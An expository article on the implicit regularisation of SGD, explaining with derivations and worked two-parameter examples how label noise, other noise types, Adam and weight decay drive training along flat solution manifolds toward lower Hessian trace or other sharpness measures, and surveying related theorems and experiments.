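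SGD has a harder time leaving a low-loss region if its noise shrinks with the loss. If the noise variance is proportional to the loss L, the difficulty of climbing to a higher loss depends on the ratio between the final and starting losses. Climbing from 0.001 to 0.01 is then as hard as climbing from 0.01 to 0.1, and a run that reaches zero loss stays there because the noise is also zero.

The variance of SGD's noise is roughly proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch size lengthens the time needed to escape a minimum as much as halving the learning rate η does. Xie et al. (2021), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, found that the number of steps needed to escape grows exponentially with B/η. They concluded that large-batch training can't search for flat minima in a realistic time.

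These long waits occur only in valleys where SGD is stable. SGD leaves unstable solutions within a few steps, as in Wu, Ma and E's experiments, because it doesn't have to climb against a pull back toward the solution. Moving along a connected solution manifold doesn't require a climb either, so with label noise and a small learning rate, it takes far fewer steps than crossing into another valley.

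## How does noise push SGD along flat directions?

On the solution manifold, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and injected label noise pushes the parameters only in directions in which the loss pulls them back. SGD still moves along the manifold because the noise keeps the parameters slightly off it, where the gradient is not exactly perpendicular to the flat directions.

The simplest case is a valley whose floor is a curve of solutions. Let λ be the curvature across the valley. At a small distance s from the floor, the loss is about ½λs². If the valley narrows in one direction, λ increases in that direction, and so does the loss at distance s. The gradient then has a small component along the valley, and a gradient step moves the parameters towards the wider part. This component is proportional to s², so it points the same way on both sides of the floor, and the movement along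 the valley adds up even though the random pushes across it average out to zero.

Write λ′ for the rate at which the curvature changes along the floor. The slope of the loss along the valley is then ½λ′s². With label noise of variance σ², a batch size of 1 and a small learning rate η, the average of s² settles at about ησ²/2. A gradient step multiplies the average slope by η, so each step moves the parameters towards lower curvature by an average of

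¼ η²σ² λ′

With many restoring directions, the settled variance is about the same in each, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian H counts equally and their sum takes the place of λ. For a batch of B examples with independent label errors, the average movement per step is

−(η²σ²/4B) · ∇ᴹ tr(H)

where ∇ᴹ is the gradient along the manifold, which keeps only the flat directions.

### The drift in the two-parameter network

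The drift can be calculated exactly in the network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with solutions uv = 1. Let r be the output minus the target that SGD uses at a given step, including any error added to that target. The gradient is (rv, ru), so a step replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. Squaring both and subtracting, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

new u² − v² = (1 − η²r²) · (old u² − v²)

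The imbalance, u² − v², determines the position along each branch of the hyperbola. It is 0 at (1, 1) and 3.75 at (2, ½). If η|r| is below 1, a step never increases the size of the imbalance, whatever the sign of r.

Without label noise, r goes to zero, so the imbalance stops changing. If SGD starts at (2, ¾), where r is 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.01, r shrinks by about 4% per step and the imbalance falls by only about 0.03% in total.

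With label noise, r² averages about σ² indefinitely, so the imbalance decays exponentially to zero. For η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, it loses 0.0025% per step and halves in about 28,000 steps. Returning to the curve is much faster. A deviation from it shrinks by a factor of e in about 24 steps near (2, ½) and 50 steps near (1, 1). On the curve, the Hessian trace is u² + v², which is smallest when u and v are equal in size. Starting from (2, ½), the average positions are approximately:

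| Steps | Imbalance | u | v | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 28,000 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 2.74 |
| 55,000 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 83,000 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 2.05 |

At (2, ½), a typical random push is about 0.01 long, while the drift along the curve is about 0.000023 per step, some 450 times smaller. The drift is still so regular that, if the label errors are Gaussian, the imbalance after 28,000 steps varies by only about 0.6% between runs.

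When u is much larger than v, label noise mostly moves v, because the gradient with respect to v is ru. If the noise moves v from its fitted value to v + δ, the output is off by uδ, and the next gradient step changes u by −ηuδ(v + δ). The term with δv averages to zero because δ is equally often positive and negative, but the term −ηuδ² always shrinks u. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds a related process in wider networks, in which label noise makes the second layer oscillate and so moves the network out of the "lazy" regime, where the parameters hardly change during training. The analysis doesn't cover nonlinear activations or classification.

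The decay rate η²σ² leaves out a correction. Because SGD fluctuates around the curve, r includes the distance from the fit as well as the label error, and its average square is 2σ²/(2 − ηλ). Near (1, 1), where the curvature λ is 2, this makes the decay rate η²σ²/(1 − η). *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives a rate of the same form for its two-factor model and points out that continuous-time analyses miss the factor 1/(1 − η). This factor raises the rate by about 1% at η = 0.01 and doubles it at η = 0.5.

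The calculation works because multiplying u by a constant and dividing v by it leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a version for any differentiable loss with this symmetry, using a continuous-time approximation of SGD. For two single parameters, the imbalance decays at a rate proportional to η/B and to the variance of the loss's derivative with respect to their product. In their simulations, gradient descent preserved the imbalance, SGD removed it, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions made it drift without limit. SGD's noise persisted in these simulations because the targets contained random errors that the model couldn't fit.

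### A local theorem

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) began the general theory of this drift in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is random motion with a pull back towards a centre, like the fluctuations of SGD in restoring directions. The paper considers a network of any shape with smooth activations, trained on squared loss with fresh label noise at every step. The drift reduces the average squared length of the output gradients, which at an interpolating solution equals the Hessian trace up to a constant that depends on how the loss is scaled.

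Their theorem covers SGD started within a distance η^0.5 of a solution and run for η^−1.6 steps. If the trace has a non-zero slope along the manifold at that solution, SGD very probably ends at least cη^0.4 away from it, for some constant c, and the trace falls by a similar amount. If the slope is zero, SGD very probably stays within η^0.44 of the solution throughout. For small η, η^0.44 is less than cη^0.4, so the theorem distinguishes between solutions that SGD drifts away from and solutions it stays near.

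The exponents follow from the speed of the drift, which is of order η² per step and so adds up to a distance of order η^0.4 after η^−1.6 steps. At η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, that is a distance of 0.025 after 2.5 million steps. This distance shrinks to zero as η does, so the theorem can't describe a substantial change in the network. Moving a fixed distance takes on the order of η^−2 steps, or 100 million at this learning rate.

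Blanc and colleagues saw much larger movements in experiments. In one, a model had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a period that grew as 1/η², as expected from the drift.

### From one neighbourhood to the next

Blanc and colleagues' local result may not extend to longer distances by applying it again at each point SGD reaches. It needs a learning rate chosen according to the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. That ratio can grow as SGD moves, so a learning rate that is small enough at the start may be too large later.

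Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, removed this obstacle by bounding the error from directions with very small curvature. Their proof compares SGD with gradient descent on a modified loss

L + (ησ²/B) · R, where R = −(1/2η) tr log(I − ηH/2)

For a limited time, SGD stays close to this smoother path, apart from oscillations that average to zero. The proof then repeats the comparison from a new reference point. Each round lowers the modified loss by at least a fixed amount until SGD gets near a stationary point, so SGD must get near one after finitely many rounds.

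When η is small, R is approximately a quarter of the Hessian trace, which gives the same drift as above. At larger learning rates, an eigenvalue λ contributes

λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + η²λ³/48 + …

so sharp directions count for more. Compared with the small-η formula, the push to reduce an eigenvalue is stronger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ/2). At η = 0.1, this is about 1.05 for λ = 1 and 2 for λ = 10. The reason is overshooting, which enlarges the variance of the fluctuations by the same factor.

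The theorem applies when SGD starts near a solution and η is clearly below 2 divided by an upper bound on the sharpness. With high probability, SGD then comes, at some step, within a distance γ of a point where the modified loss, divided by ησ²/B, has a gradient of length at most ε. Without that division, every solution would count as nearly stationary once the noise was weak enough. In one case, the number of steps is of order ε⁻⁶ + γ⁻³, ignoring logarithms and constants that grow polynomially with the size of the network. More accuracy requires weaker effective noise, from either a smaller learning rate or a larger batch.

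This covers distances that don't shrink to zero with η, but it doesn't determine the path SGD takes. The theorem also doesn't establish that SGD stays near the stationary point or that the point is a minimum of the modified loss.

Damian and colleagues tested label noise by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. They started from two solutions with 100% training accuracy. The first, found by full-batch gradient descent, had a test accuracy of 76%. The second, found by training the network to memorise random labels and then training it on the true ones, had a test accuracy of 48%. They then trained from each solution with a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. From the first solution, test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within 1% of that level. The Hessian trace fell in both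 cases. The reported results are medians of three runs.

The result fits the theory, but drift along a fixed manifold probably wasn't the only cause. The experiment used cross-entropy, and flipping labels changes which outputs minimise the expected loss. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the best difference between the class scores is ln 4, or about 1.39, so a network that starts out more confident first has to reduce that difference. Label flipping also makes the theory applicable to cross-entropy, since it puts the minimum at finite outputs.

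### The limiting equation

Li and colleagues derived an equation for the whole path over η^−2 steps. They had to separate the slow movement along the manifold from the much faster fluctuations around it, so they tracked a projected point Φ(θ) instead of the parameters θ. Φ(θ) is the solution that gradient flow reaches when it starts from θ. Gradient flow is the continuous version of gradient descent on the training loss, with no noise.

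Φ has the same value at every point on a gradient-flow path, so when steps are infinitesimal, the pull back to the manifold leaves the projected point unchanged and only noise moves it. In the two-parameter network, gradient flow preserves the imbalance u² − v², so Φ maps each point to the solution with the same imbalance. Tracking the imbalance, as in the exact calculation, is therefore equivalent to tracking Φ.

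Li and colleagues measure time in units of η^−2 steps and let η go to zero. The fluctuations around the manifold then shrink to nothing, but their effect on Φ remains. Building on a theorem that Katzenberger proved in 1991, they show that SGD's position converges in distribution to a process Y on the manifold:

dY = P C^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ[C] dt

Here P projects onto the flat directions, W is Brownian motion, and C is the covariance of the gradient noise, which can vary from point to point. The expression ∂²Φ[C] is the sum of the second derivatives of Φ, weighted by the entries of C.

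The first term is diffusion, which comes only from noise in the flat directions. The second term is drift, which has three sources. Noise in the flat directions contributes a correction that keeps Y on the curved surface. Noise in the restoring directions produces the push towards wider parts of the valley, or a different push if the noise covariance has another form. Correlation between noise in the flat and restoring directions can add a further push.

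Diffusion and drift both become noticeable after about η^−2 steps, but diffusion grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a constant drift grows linearly. With η = 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along a flat direction spreads runs by about 0.1 after 400 steps and 1 after 40,000. A constant drift of 0.000023 per step, the value at (2, ½), moves them by about 0.009 after 400 steps and 0.9 after 40,000, so diffusion would hide it over short periods.

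Label noise has no component in the flat directions at an interpolating solution, so there the diffusion term is zero. What remains, for a batch size of 1, is

dY/dt = −¼ σ² ∇ᴹ tr(H)

Individual SGD steps are random, but in the limit their combined movement along the manifold is deterministic.

Li and colleagues give this speed with a coefficient of one half in the informal explanation that opens their paper, but one quarter in their formal result. In the informal explanation, they take the variance of the fluctuations to be η in every restoring direction, for label noise of variance 1. Solving the equation they start from gives η/2, which halves the coefficient to one quarter.

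The two-parameter network confirms that the coefficient is one quarter. At (2, ½), the Hessian trace changes by about 3.64 per unit of distance along the curve. Multiplying this by ¼η²σ², with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, gives 0.000023, which matches the drift calculated directly from the imbalance. If the coefficient were one half, the imbalance would halve in 14,000 steps instead of 28,000. Damian and colleagues' formula also has a coefficient of one quarter in the small-η limit.

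Momentum changes the speed of this process more than its direction. Damian and colleagues find that a momentum coefficient β multiplies the strength of the regularisation by 1/(1 − β), which is ten at β = 0.9. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) cites a later proof that SGD with and without momentum follow the same equation for slow movement along the manifold. It also derives an equation for the Adam optimiser, which reduces a different measure of sharpness. Both SGD and Adam take roughly η^−1 steps to approach the manifold and η^−2 steps to move along it.

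### How the form of the noise sets the speed

Noise can also move SGD along the manifold in far fewer than η^−2 steps. Shalova and colleagues explain the difference by averaging the noisy loss over the noise. If this averaged loss slopes along the manifold, SGD follows the slope without needing the fluctuations, at a speed proportional to η.

With label noise, averaging adds only a constant:

average of ½(f − y − ε)² = ½(f − y)² + ½σ²

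Here f is the output, y the true target and ε the label error. The constant has no slope, so the drift must come from the fluctuations, whose variance is proportional to η. This second factor of η is why the drift from label noise is so slow.

Suppose SGD instead computes its gradient at randomly perturbed parameters. In the two-parameter network, adding independent errors of variance s² to u and v gives the averaged loss

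½(uv − 1)² + ½s²(u² + v²) + ½s⁴

The middle term decreases along the curve in the direction of lower Hessian trace. Each step now multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηs² on average. For η = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the imbalance halves in about 3,500 steps. Label noise with the same standard deviation would take about 690,000 steps to halve it.

Dropout generally belongs to the faster type, but it doesn't cause drift in every network. If dropout removes the only hidden unit in the two-parameter network, the averaged loss depends only on the product uv. That loss is the same everywhere on the curve, so dropout causes no drift along it. With several hidden units, the averaged loss also depends on how the units share the output.

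Shalova and colleagues also combined label noise with mini-batch sampling, which causes no drift by itself, and found that SGD moves in the same direction as with label noise alone. The sampling only increases the noise, in line with the factor 1/B in the drift.

Their equation for label noise provides another check on the coefficient. It has a factor of 1/(2n) for n training examples, because their squared loss lacks the usual ½ and every step uses all n examples with independent errors. Converting to the loss used here changes the factor to 1/(4n), which equals 1/(4B) when B = n.

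### Conditions on the limiting equation

Li and colleagues' theorem describes SGD after T/η² steps for any fixed T as η goes to zero. It doesn't establish how small η must be for a given network, or what happens over much longer periods. It also requires the limiting process to stay in a region from which gradient flow returns to the manifold.

The separation between fast and slow movement can fail when the learning rate is finite. A restoring direction with curvature λ settles in about 1/(2ηλ) steps, while label noise moves the parameters a noticeable distance along the manifold in about 1/(η²σ²) steps. Settling is much faster only if λ is far above ησ²/2, which is 0.0125 for η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Most measured Hessian eigenvalues lie near zero, so a real network can have many directions below this threshold. Fluctuations in those directions have not reached full size, so they contribute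 less to the drift than the equation predicts.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the Hessian has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues everywhere on the manifold. Shalova and colleagues also assume that these eigenvalues all exceed some positive minimum. A small enough η then separates the two speeds in any particular network. The two-parameter network meets both conditions, with one positive eigenvalue of at least 2 at every solution. But the number of positive eigenvalues can change where output gradients become linearly dependent, as in the network with identical targets and all weights zero. The projection Φ may not be smooth enough at such a point for the equation to make sense.

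The theorem also requires the loss to have three continuous derivatives, so it doesn't apply to the entire loss surface of a ReLU network. Shalova and colleagues suggest applying it only within a region where the loss is smooth, until SGD leaves that region. In a ReLU network, that can happen as soon as a unit switches on or off for a training example.

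## Where does the drift lead, and does it end?

In a network with one output and squared loss, injected label noise makes SGD drift towards solutions with a lower Hessian trace. Other kinds of noise and other optimisers lower other quantities, and sometimes the drift leads to a sharper solution. Researchers therefore overgeneralise from the label-noise result when they claim, as they often do, that SGD moves towards flat solutions.

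Whether curvature rises or falls during a single run depends on where the run starts, so watching it can't settle the question. If the drift leads to a solution with a Hessian trace of 10, a run that starts at 2 becomes sharper and a run that starts at 50 becomes flatter. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a network that multiplies several weight matrices together, where SGD reached the same trace from starting points with very different traces. A fairer test compares the solution SGD reaches with the flattest one that fits the data.

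### What the drift lowers

Suppose the gradient noise has the same variance s² in every direction. In a restoring direction with curvature λ, the variance of SGD's fluctuations then settles at about ηs²/(2λ). The slope along the valley is half this variance times the rate at which λ changes, which makes it proportional to the rate of change of ln λ. Adding up the restoring directions gives an average movement per step of

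−¼ η²s² · ∇ᴹ ln(λ₁λ₂…λₙ)

Li and colleagues derive the same drift towards a smaller product of the non-zero eigenvalues. Their corollary has a coefficient of one half, but their general formula gives one quarter, which agrees with this calculation.

The sum and the product of the eigenvalues can rank solutions differently. If one solution has eigenvalues 1 and 9 and another has 4 and 4, label noise favours the second because its sum is smaller (8 rather than 10), while noise of equal strength in all directions favours the first because its product is smaller (9 rather than 16).

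The Adam optimiser lowers a third quantity, the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Under label noise of variance σ², this average is about σ²Hⱼⱼ for parameter j, where Hⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. The drift therefore weights the slope of each Hⱼⱼ by 1/√Hⱼⱼ, which gives twice the slope of √Hⱼⱼ. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves that the drift can stop only where the sum of these square roots has zero slope along the manifold. The proof assumes a small learning rate η, no weight decay and a running average that changes very slowly, with each new squared gradient weighted in proportion to η².

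### How label noise can make solutions sharper

Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier theorems on label noise cover only networks with a single output. With several outputs, the drift can lead away from the flattest solution if some targets are noisier than others.

Their starting point is a line of earlier work in which SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L(θ) + (η/4) · average of |mini-batch gradient|²

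The training loss L is constant along the solution manifold, so the second term determines which solution SGD settles on. Xu and colleagues call the average squared length of the mini-batch gradient the gradient fluctuation. With one output and injected label noise, this fluctuation is proportional to the Hessian trace. With several outputs, each output's contribution to the trace is weighted by the variance of its label errors.

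They solve this problem exactly for linear networks of any depth. In the simplest interesting case, the network has two layers, two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the correct output equals the input. The label errors have variance 1 in the first output and k in the second.

Consider solutions in which each hidden unit passes on one input. Let a and b be the weights from the two hidden units to their outputs, so that the weights into those units are 1/a and 1/b. The Hessian trace is

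2(a² + 1/a² + b² + 1/b²)

which has its minimum, 8, at a = b = 1. With a batch size of 1, the gradient fluctuation is

2a² + 2kb² + (1 + k)(1/a² + 1/b²)

and this is lowest when a⁴ = (1 + k)/2 and b⁴ = (1 + k)/(2k). The two minima coincide only if k = 1:

| Noise variance k | Hessian trace where fluctuation is lowest | Fluctuation there, relative to the flattest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% |
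| 10 | 9.7 | 89% |
| 100 | 18.7 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 145.7 | 71% |

The trace grows without limit as k rises, although the fluctuation never falls by more than about 29%.

The sharpening comes from a weight that should be zero, the one from the first hidden unit to the noisy second output. Label errors in that output push this weight at every step, in proportion to the hidden unit's activity. At k = 100, the solution with the lowest fluctuation keeps that activity low with a small weight of about 0.38 into the hidden unit. It then needs a large weight of about 2.67 from the hidden unit to the first output. The large weight makes the solution sharper but adds little noise, because the label errors in the first output are small.

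The update rule confirms this result without assuming that SGD minimises fluctuation. As in the two-parameter network, the imbalance between a unit's squared outgoing and incoming weights changes only at order η². For the first hidden unit, the average change per step at a solution is

η² [(1 + k)/a² − 2a²]

which is zero at exactly the value of a given above. At the flattest solution, where a = 1, the change is η²(k − 1), so SGD leaves that solution whenever the two noise levels differ.

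Xu and colleagues prove that in deeper linear networks, all solutions with the lowest fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The sum of these eigenvalues, the Hessian trace, grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variances, and at most in proportion to that ratio.

They tested the prediction in a three-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs. When the label errors had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, SGD settled at the lowest possible trace. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 in one output, the trace rose well above the minimum, even though the total noise was lower. In another run with unequal noise, they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, and the sharpening stopped, as expected, because full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise.

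Unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. In the MNIST experiment, the label noise had a standard deviation of 10 for five digits and 1 for the other five. The curvature stopped rising at very high noise ratios. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

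These experiments show that the effect exists but give little evidence of its size in ordinary training. Several of the trained networks had only four hidden units. In the linear test, the variance of the label errors in the noisier output was 100 times that of the correct output. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could explain sharpening in language models, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs, but they didn't test this.

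The rule that SGD drifts toward solutions with less fluctuation doesn't always hold either. If the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every solution, the fluctuation is the same everywhere on the manifold, so the rule predicts no drift, but Li and colleagues' equation does. The rule also doesn't favor any solution when a network exactly fits static label errors, because the fluctuation is then zero at every solution.

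### When the drift improves predictions

A lower Hessian trace helps prediction only if it corresponds to a useful property of the learned function. In one model that Li and colleagues analyse, that property is sparsity. The target is a weighted sum of d inputs with only κ non-zero weights. The model represents each weight wⱼ as uⱼ² − vⱼ² and trains all the u's and v's.

If every input is 1 or −1, the Hessian trace at a solution is four times the sum of all uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given wⱼ, the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached only when one of the two parameters is zero. Minimising the trace therefore means fitting the data with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is a standard way to find sparse solutions, and it recovers the true weights from on the order of κ ln d examples.

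Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the lazy (or kernel) regime, where the model is almost linear in its parameters. Li and colleagues show that, for Gaussian inputs and n examples, gradient descent's expected test loss in this regime is at least 1 − n/d times the loss from always predicting zero. With d = 10,000 and κ = 50, κ ln d is about 460, and gradient descent with 460 examples would remove at most 4.6% of that loss.

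The guarantee for label noise holds for almost any starting point, but only with a small enough learning rate η and after on the order of η⁻² steps. Gradient descent without label noise also tends to reach sparse solutions in this model when the initial weights are small, so the result shows that label noise can make up for a bad starting point.

Adam's target favours sparsity even more strongly. Suppose there is one training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 1. The weights (½, ½) and (1, 0) both fit it. The lowest Hessian trace is 4 for both, but the lowest sum of square roots is about 2.83 for (½, ½) and 2 for (1, 0), so Adam's drift favours the sparse solution. In an experiment with d = 10,000 and κ = 50, SGD's test loss fell gradually as the number of training examples grew, whereas Adam's fell abruptly to near zero at about 420 examples.

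The different target may not fully explain this result. The same paper tested variants of Adam that replace the square root with other powers, as low as 0.01, and reports the same abrupt recovery even for small powers. With a power of 0.01, in theory the drift minimises the sum of |wⱼ|^0.99, which is nearly the same as SGD's target. Some other difference between the optimisers, such as how quickly they converge, may have contributed.

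Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements with two- and five-layer networks. It ended with a smaller sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, but a larger Hessian trace and a higher test loss. Earlier theory links a low trace in this model to a low-rank solution, while the sum of square roots depends on the individual diagonal entries and doesn't necessarily favour low rank.

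*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* describes how label noise can help a network with m hidden units that starts in the lazy regime. A unit counts as lazy while its weights are within 1/√m of their starting values, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, so it needs to move only slightly to leave the regime. First, the first-layer weights shrink until every unit has left the regime, which takes on the order of √(log m)/(η²σ²√m) steps. Then the hidden units increasingly align with the true solution.

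The paper also reports an experiment with ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay. Randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels at each step improved test accuracy by about 1.5%, and the networks stayed more accurate when most of their weights were removed. As in Damian and colleagues' experiment, changing labels also limits the network's confidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the drift.

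### Does the movement stop?

Under label noise with one output, Li and colleagues' limiting equation has no random term, so movement along the manifold can end at a point where the Hessian trace has zero slope. Such a point is not necessarily the flattest solution, but for the sparse model, Li and colleagues prove that the movement ends at the solution with the lowest trace. The proof needed a special argument because every possible stopping point has some parameters equal to zero, and the equation breaks down there.

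If the noise has a component in the flat directions, the movement never stops. With noise of equal strength in all directions, SGD keeps wandering over the manifold while the drift pulls it towards solutions with a small product of eigenvalues. For small learning rates, the long-run probability density on the manifold is proportional to

1/√(λ₁λ₂…λₙ)

if a long-run distribution exists. SGD would then be a third more likely to be near a solution with eigenvalues 1 and 9 than near one with eigenvalues 4 and 4.

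On the curve uv = 1, no such distribution exists, because the density falls only as 1/u far out along the curve and the total probability would be infinite. Runs therefore keep spreading outwards. This fits Ziyin and colleagues' simulations, where this kind of noise made the imbalance drift without limit.

In Wojtowytsch's continuous-time model, mini-batch noise fades with the loss, and the outcome is different. Above the threshold learning rate, SGD's long-run distribution covers the whole parameter space and is most concentrated near the manifold. The threshold is lower when there are more restoring directions, because a random push is then more likely to miss the manifold. As the learning rate falls to the threshold, the distribution collapses onto the manifold and favours flat solutions.

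This is another kind of flatness. For two restoring directions, the density in the collapsed distribution is inversely proportional to the arithmetic-geometric mean of the eigenvalues, which lies between their average and the square root of their product. The solution with eigenvalues 1 and 9 is therefore only about 1.6% more likely than the one with 4 and 4. A single small eigenvalue makes a solution much more likely only if it is extremely small.

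Below the threshold, any distribution of runs over the manifold doesn't change, because there is no noise on the manifold. Wojtowytsch expects each run to converge to a nearby solution, so the starting point matters and SGD doesn't explore the manifold. The model assumes that the loss grows faster than quadratically far away and that the manifold is bounded. Wojtowytsch calls the second assumption unrealistic in deep learning.

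### Degenerate points

The limiting equation can fail where the number of restoring directions changes. When the two-parameter network has target 0 instead of 1, for example, its solutions are the lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin. The curvature in the restoring direction is v² at the point (0, v), but at the origin the Hessian is zero in every direction.

Label noise drives SGD to this crossing point. If r is the output minus the noisy target, each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηr and u − v by 1 + ηr. As in stochastic collapse, these random factors shrink both quantities towards zero in a typical run. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, they halve about every 55,000 steps. At the origin, the gradient is zero whatever the label error, so SGD stops moving.

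A small change to the network removes this effect. If the output is u²v, every point on the line u = 0 still fits the target, and the origin is still the most degenerate of these points. But the output gradient is now zero everywhere on the line, so label errors can't push SGD off the line, and SGD can't drift towards the origin.

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, found both kinds of behaviour in experiments with two-parameter models. In one, a line of solutions with a single restoring direction led to a more degenerate point. SGD zigzagged across the line towards that point, slowing as it got closer. In the other, the line had zero curvature in both directions. SGD got stuck near the line, and its distance from the most degenerate point stayed constant, even though there was no barrier.

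These experiments compared SGD with singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in models with degenerate solutions. Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting a probability, called the posterior, based on how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. With more data, only settings very close to a perfect fit keep a noticeable probability, so the posterior concentrates where such settings fill the most volume. For example, x² is below 0.00000001 on an interval of width 0.0002, and x⁴ on one of width 0.02, so a minimum shaped like x⁴ gets far more of the probability.

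In Corlouer's first two-parameter experiment, SGD and the posterior moved towards the same point, although their distributions differed after finite training. In the second, the posterior concentrated around the most degenerate point, while SGD runs stayed spread along the line. Results were similarly split in the one-parameter experiments, where SGD crossed a barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one if the learning rate and the sharpness were high enough, but no run escaped when both minima were degenerate.

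In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) propose a closer link between SGD and Bayesian inference by modeling SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material. Under reasonable training settings, they find that SGD's local long-run distribution, if it has one, is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. In a tempered posterior, the data count for more or less than usual. The adjustment for reachability could allow for lines where SGD gets stuck.

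The blog post *my impression of singular learning theory* doubts that the theory applies to real networks, because its author sees no mechanism that would attract SGD to the special points where broad basins intersect. Label noise provides such a mechanism in the network with output uv, but not in the one with output u²v. Whether SGD reaches the most degenerate point therefore depends on whether noise still acts on the way there. Experiments with one or two parameters can't establish whether it does in large networks.

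The way a model uses its parameters can also create sticky points on purpose. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, replace each weight w with

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

When u = 0 and v = ±1, the weight is ±1 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero, so SGD stops changing it regardless of the data. Each step multiplies u by some factor, and the noise drives u to zero if the logarithm of that factor is negative on average. In a test of recovering interactions of 1 or −1 in a model of magnetism, relying on this noise worked about as well as adding a tuned penalty to the loss.

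## How does weight decay act on the flat directions?

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½α|θ|² to the training loss, where α is the weight-decay coefficient. Each step then becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηα)θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient of the training loss counteracts this shrinkage in restoring directions but not in flat ones, so even a very small α eventually determines where the parameters go along the flat directions. The effect doesn't depend on noise, so it is just as strong under full-batch gradient descent.

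*The Geometry of Grokking* illustrates this with a model that multiplies three inputs by the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and adds the results. In the single training example, every input is 1 and the target is 3, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3 fit it. These solutions form a plane, and the one with the smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), is also the only one that gives the correct sum for all inputs.

The curvature perpendicular to the plane is 3. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, each step multiplies the fitting error by about 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, so the error halves in about 2 steps. Along the plane, only weight decay acts. It multiplies the distance to (1, 1, 1) by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 per step, so the distance halves in about 700 steps.

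A run that starts at (4, 1, 1) therefore gets close to (3, 0, 0) almost at once and then moves in a straight line towards (1, 1, 1). The training loss falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 7 steps. The average loss on new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution is about 3 near (3, 0, 0) and takes about 2,300 steps to fall to a hundredth of that. The weights end slightly off the plane, with a sum of 2.99, because weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero.

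Label noise would not move this model along the plane at all, since the Hessian is the same at every solution. In the two-parameter network with solutions uv = 1, both effects lead to the same place. If r is the output minus the target SGD uses, a step with weight decay multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by

(1 − ηα)² − η²r²

With the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient α both at 0.01, weight decay alone halves the imbalance in about 3,500 steps, compared with 28,000 for label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lowering α to 0.00125 would make the two equally strong. The effect of weight decay scales with η and that of label noise with η², so weight decay matters relatively more at low learning rates.

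### The two-phase theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training splits into the same two phases for a broad class of losses. They study gradient flow, so there is no noise and no overshooting. As α goes to zero, the path over any fixed length of time approaches the path without weight decay, which leads to a point on the solution manifold. Over times of order 1/α, or about 1/(ηα) steps, it approaches a path along the manifold that follows

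dθ/dt = −Pθ

Here P projects onto the flat directions, and t is time in units of 1/α. The norm falls fastest in the direction −θ, so −Pθ is the direction along the manifold in which it falls fastest.

The proof tracks the same projected point Φ(θ) that Li and colleagues used for label noise. The pull back to the manifold doesn't move this point, so only weight decay does. Weight decay also holds the parameters a distance of order α off the manifold, but the loss gradient there has a component of only order α² along the flat directions, which is negligible next to weight decay's pull of order α.

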